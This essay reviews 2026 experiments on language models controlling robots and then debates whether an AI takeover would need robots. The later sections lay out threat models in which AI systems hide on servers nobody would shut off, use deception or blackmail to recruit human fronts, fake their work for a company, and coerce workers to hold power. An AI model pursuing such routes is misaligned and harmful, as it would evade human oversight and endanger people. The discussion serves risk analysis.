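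The robot's job was to deliver butter in an office. Five tasks each covered part of the job: finding the packages by the door, working out which bag held the butter (one had a label about refrigeration), noticing that the customer had moved, waiting until the customer had taken the butter, and planning a long route in legs of at most four metres. The sixth task was a full delivery within 15 minutes. Each model tried each task five times. Three people also steered the robot through a web page, using the same tools as the models and without knowing the tasks or the layout beforehand.

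The people completed 95% of the tasks on average. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40%. Claude Opus 4.1 completed 37% and GPT-5 completed 30%. The people used the same wheels and camera as the models, so the robot's hardware can't be the cause of the gap.

No model detected that the customer had gone. Grok 4 returned to its charger six seconds after reporting that it had delivered the butter. Claude Opus 4.1 turned a few times to get a better view of a bag, wrote "I'm lost!" and gave up. It scored 60% at planning a route in short legs, but Sharrock and colleagues attribute this to luck, because the models kept choosing points on the far side of walls and the robot happened to drift round the corner during the failed attempts.

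These failures show a lack of spatial and social common sense more than a lack of physical skill. They are evidence against the generality of the 2025 models at least as much as against the idea that general intelligence brings physical skill. A system that can't tell whether its customer is in the room has a gap in its intelligence, even if it is good at mathematics.

Google had trained one of the entrants, Gemini ER 1.5, specifically to reason about physical settings, and it completed only 27% of the tasks. Sharrock and colleagues conclude that such training doesn't help, but their evidence is thin. Each model made 30 attempts, of which ER 1.5 completed 8 and Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 12. Google also hasn't said whether it built ER 1.5 on the Pro model or on the smaller Flash model, whose response time it resembles.

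### Fetching a beach ball

Two months earlier, Anthropic had tested how much an LLM helps people who know little about robots. In *Project Fetch* (2025), it randomly divided eight of its staff into two teams, one with Claude and one without, and gave each a four-legged robot. Each team had to get its robot to fetch a beach ball, first with the manufacturer's controller, then with a program it wrote itself, and finally with no human steering.

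The team with Claude finished seven of the eight tasks, and the other team finished six. On the tasks that both finished, the Claude team took about half as long. Most of its advantage came from connecting a laptop to the robot and its sensors, which was surprisingly awkward. The other team believed false information online, rejected the easiest method and eventually needed a hint. The Claude team's speed also led to a mistake. It told its robot to walk at one metre per second for five seconds when the other team's table was less than five metres away, and an organiser had to grab the robot. Neither team got its robot to bring the ball back by itself.

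The experiment was very small, with two teams working for one day. All the participants used Claude daily at work, so the team without it may have been slower than people who had never relied on it.

Claude Opus 4.1, the model that helped the team, had failed when the researchers let it try alone, because it couldn't work out how to connect to the robot. In June 2026, *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) repeated the test with Claude Opus 4.7 and no team. A researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first prompt and approved commands. On the four tasks that both human teams had finished, Opus 4.7 took an average of 9 minutes 35 seconds, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 minutes for the team without. It wrote about a tenth as much code as the team with Claude.

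That is an enormous change in ten months, but the timed tasks mostly measured programming, such as reading the robot's camera and detecting the ball in its video. The robot's own software moved its legs. Opus 4.7 could get the robot behind the ball but couldn't control how the robot knocked it well enough to bring it home.

The human volunteers had failed at the same point. With some practice, they could nudge the ball home using the hand controller, but they couldn't write a program to do it. A colleague with more robotics experience later succeeded, and Ilie and colleagues think it very likely that current Claude models could too, with more time and support. They attribute the improvement since 2025 to general scaling, because Anthropic had made no concerted effort to teach its models robotics. If they are right, this is some of the better evidence that general ability carries over to robotics,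 at least to the parts that resemble software work.

### From motor commands to instructions

The most systematic test, *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, July 2026), gave twelve models several bodies to control and varied how much help they got. At the lowest level, the model set joint forces or moved a gripper step by step. It could also write a program to do this, or design a reward and train a neural network. At the highest level, it gave instructions to a policy that someone else had already trained.

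| Body | Step-by-step commands | Model writes a program | Ready-made policy underneath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree Go2, four legs, 12 joints | Opus 4.6 kept it balanced but couldn't make it stand up | Best models balanced it for nearly two seconds | Best score 54 out of 100 on eleven navigation tasks |
| Unitree G1 humanoid, 29 joints | No model made it stand up | Some progress on balance, but no model made it stand up | The only level at which models got much traction |
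| Fixed arm with gripper | 0 to 5.5% of kitchen tasks | Not part of the test | Far higher success, but below the policy alone |

Even the results for legs overstate what the models can do, because the researchers paused the simulation whenever a model generated a response. Balancing in real time would take about 83 commands a second. The models produced one every 2.5 to 5 seconds, which is 200 to 400 times too slow.

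On the robot arm, a ready-made policy, the VLA MolmoAct, proposed each movement, and the LLM could accept, change or replace it. Every LLM did worse on the standard tasks than MolmoAct did alone. Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model overall, did worse than two older Claude models because it overrode good suggestions too often. But it solved a significant portion of three new tasks that MolmoAct could not do at all. LLMs therefore seem most useful for tasks that a specialised policy has not been trained to do, though this finding is tentative because each model made only 36 attempts.

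Most of the models performed about the same when they were allowed to reason for longer, and on some tasks they did worse, which is some evidence that physical skill doesn't come from reasoning. Mythos Preview was an exception on the navigation tasks, where its score rose from 40 at its lowest reasoning setting to 54 at its highest.

Small pieces of information helped much more. Giving the models the robot's heading in degrees improved every configuration's performance on the navigation tasks. On a set of ten arm tasks, a cursor that reported the object and distance at a chosen point in the image raised Mythos Preview's success rate from 6% to 32%. Much of the models' apparent clumsiness was poor orientation. They showed the same weakness when controlling the real robot dog. None could steer it once around an office corridor, and Grok 4.1 Fast charged at a glass door after seeing its target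 reflected there.

A test with drones had a similar result. Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot* describes asking models to write software that would let a small drone find and follow a person in an office. Claude Fable 5 matched or beat a baseline that people had built with AI help on four of the five subtasks. On the fifth, turning video of the office into a 3D model, the best models got less than halfway to the baseline. In the full test, Fable 5 mistook a wall for a doorway and flew the drone into it.

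### A robot upgrade without touching the robot

Phillip Isola, a computer scientist at MIT, thinks the spread of LLM-controlled robots may matter more than how good any one of them is. In *Robot-Use Agents* (2026), he compares the LLM to a puppeteer. Companies now mostly run a robot's intelligence on the robot itself, using a model that engineers have adapted to that body. This takes deliberate effort for each type of machine, so it happens slowly.

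An LLM runs in a data centre, isn't tied to one body, and can already serve an enormous number of users. Connecting a robot to it takes only a software update that sends the robot's sensor readings to the LLM and the LLM's commands back, with no new motors, sensors or chips. On this argument, a robot with no intelligence today could be under an AI's control tomorrow, and every improvement to the LLM would improve all the connected robots at once.

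Isola concedes that LLM-controlled robots still perform far worse than dedicated systems. LLMs think slowly, and the internet connection adds delay. They may also be less reliable than established systems, which is a serious problem where mistakes are dangerous. He suspects engineers can overcome these limits.

Phase two of Project Fetch supports the argument about connection, since Opus 4.7 did in minutes what had taken people hours. Butter-Bench is a reason for caution about using one mind for any body. Until the researchers told the models that the robot had wheels, the models tried to take it down stairs. The researchers could fix that with a sentence, but as Sharrock and colleagues point out, nobody can list every such limitation for a more complicated machine. A software update also can't make a factory arm see if it has no camera.

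### GPT-6 Astra picks things up

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, four days before Isola's essay appeared. An employee on its robotics team soon posted a video in which Astra used a cheap arm to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge, improving it over several attempts. Earlier models had mostly given instructions to a robot policy, while Astra specified the gripper's positions itself. Williams quotes Haoxiang You, a doctoral student at Yale, as saying that it was "not very useful" yet but had "kind of shocked people".

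The tests that followed explain both reactions. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) reports Astra's results on the simulated version of RoboDojo, a set of 42 tasks on which researchers had already scored 40 robot policies. Astra came first, although it succeeded in only 22.5% of its attempts. The best specialised policy, DM0.5, succeeded in 19.3%, and GPT-5.5 in less than 1%.

| Success rate | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 |
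|---|---|---|
| Generalization | 30.5% | 11.0% |
| Tasks labelled "open" | 31.0% | 2.1% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% |
| Long tasks | 8.3% | 19.5% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% |

The LLM was better at handling variety, while the specialist was better at precision and long sequences, roughly as one would expect from a general reasoner with no practice using a gripper. According to Leet and colleagues, the same team also tried Astra on real robot arms but stopped after 33 recorded trials because Astra kept ordering unsafe movements that damaged the hardware.

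Success rates varied even more in a test by the robotics group Robocurve. 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) ("The OpenAI of robotics turns out to be OpenAI?") reports that Astra put a red block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. The article also reports that an attempt to have Astra directly control a four-legged robot's walking, at 50 commands a second, lasted five seconds.

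Astra did much better with more time. In *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation*, Jia, Lin and colleagues (2026) let it write and run programs as well as command the arms. The tasks included assembling parts, throwing at a target and folding a towel, and Astra succeeded at least 80% of the time in seven of the eight set-ups. Leet and colleagues note that this took tens of minutes and cost tens of dollars.

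Leet and colleagues ran nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on six real tasks, with 20 attempts at each and only 40 actions allowed per attempt. GPT-6 Astra marked every model's attempts, including its own, and progress earned partial credit. The best model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, scored 48.4%. The record score doubled about every 54 days between July and October 2026, but one more doubling would take it to 97%, so the trend can't last long on this test.

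The researchers attribute the stronger models' success to how they dealt with an ambiguous sensor reading. When a gripper pinches the thin wall of a bowl, it closes almost completely, so its sensor gives the same reading whether or not it has the bowl. The stronger models lifted the gripper to check. Weaker ones often misread the sensor and wasted actions on regrasping a bowl they already held. Better reasoning improved handling with the same gripper, as all five stronger models stacked the bowls in at least 70% of attempts and none of the four weaker ones did so in more than 25%.

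More thinking also seems to have helped here, unlike in July. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored 38.2% at its high reasoning setting and about 48.3% at extra-high. The test may favour slower models, though, because it limits the number of actions but not the time. Gemini 4 Argon, the slowest model, completed about seven subtasks an hour and sometimes left an arm outstretched for so long that the arm overheated.

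Other tests also found that language models were better at understanding tasks than at handling objects. *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (2026) reports that an agent using Astra had the highest success rate on short tasks, 73.2%, and completed a new combination of instructions that both robot-trained policies tested on it failed. In a simulated contest called RoboColiseum, four LLMs beat specialised policies at following instructions and spatial understanding, but all four lost to one of those policies at jobs such as opening doors and pouring, according to 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*. One model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly. When the researchers told it to use the handles, it lifted the pot properly with both hands.

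Connecting an LLM to a robot through text may itself reduce performance. Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, reports a small test by the data company Toloka. Astra succeeded 90% of the time when it looked at images and steered the arm itself, but only 25% of the time on an easier test where it chose from text descriptions of ready-made movements. A planner that can only choose from a short list of movements can't make small corrections, however well it understands the scene.

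徐 (2026), in *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* ("The Astra shock wave and 50 days in the robot industry"), reported that Wang Xingxing, the founder of the robot maker Unitree, said his biggest mistake had been not believing in AI enough, and that robots might tidy rooms on command by the end of 2026 or in 2027. Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, doubted that Astra would take over robotics. He told Williams that it is too slow and doesn't react well enough to sudden changes. It is also too large to run on a robot, which would still need a small local model in case the connection failed.

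### The models of November

The robotics company XDOF tests models on 16 tasks with a real two-armed robot, repeating each task 30 times. Astra completed 19.6% of its attempts, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 41.2% two months later. GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model to tie a knot in a rope and the first to spread out a T-shirt, a task that earlier models had failed in all 143 attempts, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) ("GPT-6.2 Astra hits the robot models hard again").

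Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines many such tests into one rating. LLMs now hold the first two places, ahead of every model designed for robots. GPT-6.2 Astra's odds of outscoring π0, the best policy of October 2024, are about 100 to 1. But on the hardest tasks of one real-robot test, the top LLM succeeds only about one time in ten, and each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115 in computing. Playground, whose business is evaluating robot models, projects that the success rate could rise to nine in ten within a year if the pace since September holds, or to about one in four at the slower pace of the past two years. The forecast therefore depends heavily on three months of data.

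*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 25 November 2026) reported how well language models controlled a simulated Unitree G1. Each model practised each of ten tasks five times, then attempted each task in ten new scenes, keeping only the notes and code it had written. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts and Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at playing a given melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart.

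Every model also walked the robot to its goal in every navigation attempt. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models got only five dishes into the rack, and no model ended a laundry attempt with anything in the washing machine. The piano and abacus tasks require working out an answer and making a few accurate pushes. Laundry is soft, tangled and different every time, and handling it is harder than working out what to do with it.

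### How separate reasoning and skill still are

Results from 2026 make it hard to think of reasoning and physical skill as nearly separate. That view was reasonable in 2025, when a standard vision-language model completed none of the Robot Olympics tasks. In *VIA* (2026), unmodified coding agents operated robots through a visual interface. Their success rate rose from 38% with a weaker OpenAI model to 73% with a stronger one and 100% with GPT-6 Astra. Across 21 LLMs, Playground found a rank correlation of 0.81 between skill at coding and skill with robots, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

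It's less clear that general intelligence explains all of this success. The newest leaders are much better with robots than their coding scores predict. In Playground's index, where a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of winning, GPT-6.2 Astra is 382 points above the trend (about nine times the odds) and Claude Fable 5.2 is 190 points above it (about three times). Adjusting for general intelligence scores as well barely changes this. Playground believes that the companies have been training these models specifically for robots, though its results can't confirm that. Google's models look like a comparison case. Between two versions of Gemini 4, the average coding percentile rose from 64 to 84, but the odds of winning with robots rose by only about half.

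If Playground is right, the latest scores partly reflect practice, as any trained robot policy's scores do. The results up to September are then a better test of the claim that general intelligence brings physical skill, and they support a limited version of it. A capable LLM can work out where to grip, notice that it has missed and try something else, even with objects and instructions that no robot team prepared it for. But this doesn't make it quick and precise, as human hands are, so human-level dexterity is still well beyond these systems.

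The slowness may matter less than it seems, because an LLM doesn't have to make every movement itself. It can write a controller that runs at full speed, as in *ACE-CaP-0*, or do the work of the engineers who train one. 机器之心 describes a researcher who gave Astra recordings from a real robot and got back a working simulation of the scene, which is one of the harder steps in training a policy. Designing the training itself has proved more difficult. In July, Berman and colleagues gave models four hours and a graphics chip to train a policy for getting the humanoid to stand up, and none succeeded.

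## Whether an AI takeover would need robots

The best-known arguments that AI could take over rest on planning, persuasion and hacking, all of which software can do without a body. Pointing out that a robot's backflip is only a narrow skill therefore doesn't answer them.

Some writers think that an AI with no body could gain power through the internet, money and human helpers, and acquire robots later. Others point out that human workers keep AI supplied with electricity and chips, so an AI that killed everyone before it had robots or some other substitute for those workers would soon stop running. Sceptics of AI takeover expect this dependence to protect people for decades.

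### Gaining power through the internet

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues in the Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AI systems could overthrow humanity without bodies or superhuman intelligence. He assumes that they want to and that they cooperate to do it, and asks only whether they could succeed. He also assumes that each AI can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do.

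The AI systems' advantage is in numbers. Training a system takes far more computing than running it, so Karnofsky estimates that the company that trained the first such system could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year. That is more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves. The copies could then earn money and rent more computers to run more copies. The estimate assumes a system built around 2036, and it would be too high if each copy had to do a lot of slow reasoning that takes a lot of computing. But even a tenth as many copies would be tens of millions of skilled workers.

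Karnofsky argues that switching off the computers would not be a reliable defence, because the AIs would first look for servers that nobody would switch off. They could use payment, deception or blackmail to get people to rent property in their own names, which would look to the authorities like ordinary private business. They could also fake their results on a company's servers, so that they seemed to work for the company while working for themselves. Once they had a safe base, they could develop weapons, or get people to manufacture robots with hidden back doors.

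Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take a similar view in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they’re digital?*, a web page accompanying their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They note that crime bosses have run their empires from prison. When OpenAI withdrew its model GPT-4o, many users demanded it back, although the model had not been trying to recruit supporters. An LLM also caused hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that didn't exist. These cases show that software can accidentally get large numbers of people to act, but complaining to a company or going to a parade is a small act compared with helping an AI seize power.

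Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI could use robots, either by hacking them or because companies might put AI in charge of them, as the makers of robot-use agents already do on a small scale. But they think it plausible that a superintelligent AI would need only a couple of human assistants with access to a biology laboratory.

### Lee's doubts about intelligence and power

Timothy B. Lee expects AI to become very intelligent but doubts that intelligence would give it control of the physical world. *The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats*, published in his newsletter Understanding AI in 2023, uses the physicist Leo Szilard as an example. Szilard realised in 1939 that nuclear fission could make a powerful bomb, but he couldn't build one on his own. Building one took tens of thousands of people and billions of dollars, and in the end President Truman decided how to use it. An AI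 with an idea for a new weapon would need the same kind of help. Lee doubts that software with no friends, no family and no way to meet anyone in person could find people who would work for it secretly for months or years.

A rough calculation with invented numbers supports him on secrecy. If each helper has a 1% chance per year of telling someone, ten helpers would keep the secret for a year about 90% of the time, a hundred about 37% of the time, and a thousand almost never. But most helpers might not know there was a secret. Most workers on the bomb project didn't know they were making a bomb, and an AI could likewise use a human front to place ordinary orders with ordinary companies.

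Lee replied to Yudkowsky and Soares in Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* (2025). He argues that living things, wars and elections are so complex that even a superintelligent AI would have to run slow experiments and would often be wrong. He adds that people could ask other AIs for help, so the best AI would face humanity advised by the second-best, which might be only a few months behind.

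Karnofsky had already considered a balance of power among AIs, and he thinks it fails if the AIs have goals different from ours and are willing to cooperate against us. So a lot depends on whether AIs from rival companies would side with people or with one another, and having more robots wouldn't determine which they would do.

Lee advises keeping people in charge of power stations, factories and weapons, and keeping the most critical computers off the internet. He found the record of past attacks reassuring. An expert told him that the three most significant hacks of physical systems in the previous 15 years were a worm that slowed Iran's uranium enrichment, a power cut that affected about 200,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and an attack that closed an American fuel pipeline for a few days. Lee wrote that even if AI made such attacks 100 times more common and 10 times more damaging, they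 would be a nuisance. That seems to understate the danger. Three attacks in 15 years would become 20 a year, some cutting off power to two million people. This would be a serious problem, though not a takeover.

### Why killing everyone first would be a mistake

Even if an AI could kill everyone, doing so might destroy the AI. AI Impacts, a research group, points out that people run the power stations and make the replacement parts. AI processors last about five to seven years, and making new ones involves one of the most complicated supply chains in the world. Much of the necessary knowledge exists only in engineers' heads. An AI could try to work this out alone after killing everyone, but its survival would depend on skills it had never tested.

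An AI could test beforehand whether it can make chips or run its own power grid, but AI Impacts argues that people would notice this more easily than they would detect that it was lying about its goals. However, if companies are paying to automate chip factories and power stations, an AI that learns to run them will look like a successful product, and people who see the tests will have no reason to be alarmed.

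An AI might also settle for worse chips. Manufacturers choose methods that make chips cheaply in huge quantities, but an AI with no competitors could accept a slower method with simpler machines. It would then need fewer skills, though it would still have to mine, refine, build and repair things.

The argument applies only to an AI that has long-term goals and therefore needs to survive. AI Impacts acknowledges that people sometimes commit murder-suicide, and an AI could do the equivalent on purpose or by misjudging its own abilities. So self-preservation is a reason to expect an ambitious AI to wait, but some AIs might not.

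Killing everyone would be difficult. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, describes how his team looked for ways AI could cause human extinction. They concluded that detonating all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The team considered a combination of engineered diseases a plausible threat, but an AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. A few hundred megatons of very powerful greenhouse gases could also make the planet uninhabitable. Vermeer concludes that the AI would have to be able to operate without human support, because it would have more to do after society began to collapse.

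This is good evidence that a sudden massacre by an AI that still needs people would probably fail to cause extinction. It is much weaker evidence against takeover, because conquerors rarely need to kill everyone. Germany's bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940 killed around a thousand people in a country of about nine million, and the Dutch army surrendered almost at once. An AI that gained control first would have plenty of time to decide what to do with the people under it.

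### Ten years or fifty

In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, defines the term more exactly by imagining that every human suddenly dies. The AI population is self-sufficient if it could then keep making more copies of itself indefinitely, using the chips, power stations, factories and robots already in place. It would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, make the wafers into chips, and repair everything that broke.

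The definition depends on what companies have built as well as on what AI can do. An AI with the skills to run a power station still couldn't run one if people had never given it the robots it needed. Cotra says in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that she wouldn't expect this gap between skills and equipment to last more than a couple of years in the AI industry, because companies would race to automate their own production.

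Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years of January 2026 and is more likely than not within ten. Lee thinks the chance of it within twenty years is less than 10%. His median estimate is fifty years, and he thinks there is a 10 or 20% chance it never happens. They explain why they disagree in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate.

Cotra is confident largely because she expects AI to automate AI research first. In Planned Obsolescence she describes three levels of automation for any industry. *Adequacy* is when machines could produce something, however slowly, without people. *Parity* is when removing the machines would hurt more than removing the people. *Supremacy* is when removing the people would help, as it already does in chess. No industry has been at even the lowest level for long. A farm full of modern machinery, for example, would still grow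 nothing if nobody worked there.

Ajeya Cotra expected AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity a couple of years after that, and supremacy within another year. The resulting systems should learn physical jobs from far less data than today's systems need. According to *Ajeya Cotra on whether it’s crazy that every AI company’s safety plan is ‘use AI to make AI safe’*, a summary of an earlier interview, she thinks AIs would then use human labour to build robots, and within one or two years could run chip factories, make repairs and supply raw materials without people.

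Lee doubts that anything physical will happen so quickly, because of his experience reporting on robots. Six years before the debate, he saw small delivery robots working well on a university campus and wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. The company behind them has grown a lot since then, but they still haven't. He isn't sure exactly why, but suspects a combination of reliability, maintenance and thin profits. He expects that even after someone builds a prototype with all the abilities of a human worker, producing 100 million or a billion robots that are cheap and easy to repair would take 10 to 20 years.

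Repair is central to his case. A human body can work for decades and heal a cut finger, but a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week isn't worth buying, however clever its software is. Cotra thinks that robots' "brains" limit them more than their bodies do. If she is right, better AI could quickly make existing machines much more useful, though it couldn't stop a motor from wearing out. It could diagnose the fault and direct another robot to replace the motor, provided that robots could do repairs and people or machines were making the motors.

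They also disagree about *tacit knowledge*, know-how that people haven't written down. Lee asks how long it would take to restart the world's chip factories if everyone in the industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained. He thinks it would quite possibly take decades, because thousands of specialists know which settings a particular machine needs and what goes wrong without those settings.

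Cotra gives two answers. The first is that companies have a strong reason to train AI on those jobs, so by then AI would already have much of the knowledge. The second is that AI might become so good at learning that it could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Her first answer seems more convincing for chip factories, because demand for AI chips already exceeds supply. It is less convincing for the thousands of obscure suppliers further up the chain, as the debate's moderator, Clara Collier, pointed out. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to cover those. That depends on whether skills transfer to unfamiliar jobs, and robots in 2026 still fail at such jobs far too often to run a mine.

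Lee's thought experiment is also harsher than a takeover would probably be, because an AI that planned ahead wouldn't let the specialists vanish until it had learned what they knew. Their tacit knowledge would give an AI good reason to keep people around for a long time, but it is weak evidence that the AI couldn't be in charge while they worked.

### AI bosses and human hands

People could do the physical work while AI made the decisions. Cotra asked Lee to imagine an AI population that depends on a thousand unskilled workers, each wearing a head camera and an earpiece for instructions. Lee agreed that AI could run a whole society this way a decade or more before robots could replace human workers, if people were willing to tolerate it, though he hoped they wouldn't be.

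Lee and Cotra disagreed about how many people it would take. Lee thought it would take tens of millions, but was unsure whether the number might be higher or lower. Robots might do 99% of a job, but someone has to be present for the remaining 1%, whether at a mine in Chile, up a telephone pole or in a crawl space under a building. Those places are far apart, so one person can't cover many of them. Cotra thought the number could fall to thousands of people working alongside millions of robots.

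She guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to keep today's AI systems running, and she wants researchers to map the whole supply chain and track how the number changes. The number matters because a workforce of tens of millions is hard to coerce and could shut the systems down by refusing to work. Once an AI needed only hundreds or thousands of people, it might find enough who were willing to help it, or threaten enough others into helping.

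AI already manages a few workers. Luna, an agent that Andon Labs built on Anthropic's Claude models, manages Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco. *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that Luna's first dismissal came in August 2026. The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the policy it wrote. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) adds that Luna warned the employee repeatedly before recommending dismissal, that humans reviewed and carried out the decision, and that Luna had trouble acting without direct prompts.

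So people will work under an AI manager, at least when other people employ them and can overrule it. Luna's lapses also show that it is far from being able to run an economy. Managing a shop differs from proving a theorem because it involves following up on things over weeks, and Luna needed a reminder from a human colleague to do that.

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) estimates that, even before capable robots exist, AI might increase the world's physical output about tenfold by directing human workers. Better instructions might make each worker about twice as productive, and better-run firms might triple output again. Moving people from office jobs that AI had taken over into manual work might double the number of manual workers. These factors multiply to 12, which Forethought rounds to 10.

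This is probably optimistic. A factor of three for better management assumes that ordinary firms could match the best ones, but some of the best firms' advantage comes from equipment, location or customers that others can't copy. Not all office workers would make good roofers, either. But even a doubling of output would matter, because people could build the robots that later replaced them.

### Biological routes

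A self-sufficient AI might not use robots in the usual sense. Cotra can imagine a superintelligent system in a data centre directing people and robots in laboratory research until they produced tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. If that worked, AI could avoid having to mass-produce robot hands. Bacteria, which are also tiny, already copy themselves within hours from common materials.

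Lee doesn't rule this out, but he expects it to take decades. He draws an analogy with aircraft, which surpass birds in many ways, yet nobody knows how to build one that is as energy-efficient as a bird and can land on a branch. Living cells may also have abilities, such as self-repair, that require a completely different technology from steel and plastic.

To get from bacteria to an industrial base, an AI would need microscopic machines that it could direct, and that could either run its software or build the chips to do so. No one has shown that this is possible, and slow laboratory work would limit even a very intelligent designer. But the biological route is the main reason slow progress in robotics can't give a firm lower limit on when AI might stop needing people. Cotra and Lee disagree about this route because they disagree about how quickly a mind much better than ours could invent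 radically new technology, and robot videos provide no evidence on that.

### How fast robots could multiply

Suppose that factories make 10,000 humanoid robots this year and that production doubles every year. After t years, annual production is

P(t) = 10,000 × 2^t

After ten years, production has grown by a factor of 1,024, to about 10.2 million robots a year. This result depends heavily on the doubling time.

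| Production doubles every | Robots made per year after ten years |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 10.5 billion |
| 1 year | 10.2 million |
| 2 years | 320,000 |
| 8 years | 24,000 |

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that production had been doubling every six months. Robot arms are a much older industry, and their production doubles only about every eight years. Denain and Rivière don't trust the humanoid trend, because it starts from a tiny number and because most buyers want the machines for research or marketing. If humanoids don't become useful, those buyers will eventually have enough of them.

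If robots become useful, a doubling every year isn't particularly fast. Denain and Rivière looked at how sudden demand affected production of wartime aircraft, tanks, synthetic rubber and drones. They then asked how fast the world could be producing robots by the end of 2030 if demand for them surged at the end of 2027.

| Robots per year | Achievable | Ambitious but plausible | Difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
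| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | Over 15 million |
| Four-legged robots | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million or more |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

By comparison, doubling every year from 16,000 in 2025 would give only about 512,000 humanoids in 2030.

The main obstacle is a part called a reducer, a set of gears that turns a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement a joint needs. A typical humanoid has 20 to 40 of them. Current world output of the scarcest types could supply about 500,000 humanoids a year, a limit the 10,000-robot example would reach between its fifth and sixth years. Reducers are much easier to make than chips, so Denain and Rivière expect supply to grow. Building new factories would add further delay, taking six to nine months in China at the fastest and usually two years or more in the West. Making 10 million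 humanoids a year would take roughly 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, which is a lot but within the car industry's experience.

The example has a weaker point than its growth rate, which is that it doesn't specify how long the robots last. If each one works for five years, about 20 million are in service by the end of the tenth year, but if each one breaks permanently after a week, the same factories keep fewer than 200,000 working at any time. Lee accepts that manufacturing growth becomes fairly predictable once it starts, but he thinks nobody can extrapolate durability.

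Twenty million durable robots might be enough to sustain a fairly small AI population, or they might be far too few. Cotra says millions of bodies would be needed, while Lee estimates that the last 1% of jobs alone would need tens of millions of people. Counting robots this way also treats them as interchangeable, but robots that can only carry boxes can't replace one that can repair a lithography machine, however many of them there are.

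Denain and Rivière mostly leave out robots that build robots, and assume that ordinary human managers and workers run the expansion. Forethought considers what happens afterwards, when robots and other machines can do every job needed to make more of themselves. A network of mines and factories would copy itself collectively, without any single robot doing so alone.

Forethought estimates the first doubling time in two ways. The first compares what factories produce with what they cost. In 2022 the physical capital in American manufacturing was worth about 2.1 times the value the sector added that year, which suggests a doubling time of about two years. Good AI management might cut that to a year or less. The second method estimates how soon a robot could pay for itself. A robot that works day and night at twice the average worker's speed would do the work of six people who each earn $40,000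 a year, or $240,000 in total. If the robot costs $100,000, it pays for itself in five months. The estimate rises to about a year once it includes the cost of building new factories quickly.

Forethought acknowledges that both estimates are rough. The first treats a dollar's worth of any product as if it could become a dollar's worth of machines, but a food factory can't make gears. The second values a robot at a human wage, although wages for manual work would fall if millions of tireless robots competed for it. Both estimates also begin only once AI can control robots as well as people control their bodies, which Lee thinks is far away.

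After that, growth could speed up as robots became cheaper to make. Forethought expects the robot population to double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles. Suppose the growth rate doubles after every three doublings of the population, and the first three take a year each. The next three take six months each, the three after that take three months each, and the tenth takes about six weeks, so ten doublings take about 5.4 years instead of ten. Shortages of materials, energy or land would eventually slow this growth, and people could also decide to slow it. But the possible acceleration explains why someone can expect robots to remain scarce for years and still expect a very fast change once they can build each other.

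### Seizing power, keeping it and surviving alone

These forecasts matter less for seizing power than for other parts of a takeover, because an AI might seize power without robots. Governments and companies already carry out decisions through people who follow instructions, so an AI that controlled enough of the instructions, money or secrets could act through those people. Robots would give it other options, especially if armies had already automated their weapons. People could also use such machines to seize power. Whether a takeover without robots would succeed depends on how well AI can persuade, hack and cooperate, and on how well people defend themselves. Lee's arguments are strongest on this question because they address these factors as well as manual dexterity.

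An AI would need robots more to keep power than to take it. If it relied on tens of millions of workers, they could strike or sabotage the electricity supply. But it might still keep control. Some human dictators have ruled for decades while depending entirely on other people's labour, because each worker has more to lose by resisting alone than by going along. An AI could use the same methods, and in her newsletter Cotra considers it plausible that AI could keep firm control while it still needed people for important physical work. Robots would make its position safer because it would need fewer people's cooperation and its robot guards wouldn't change sides.

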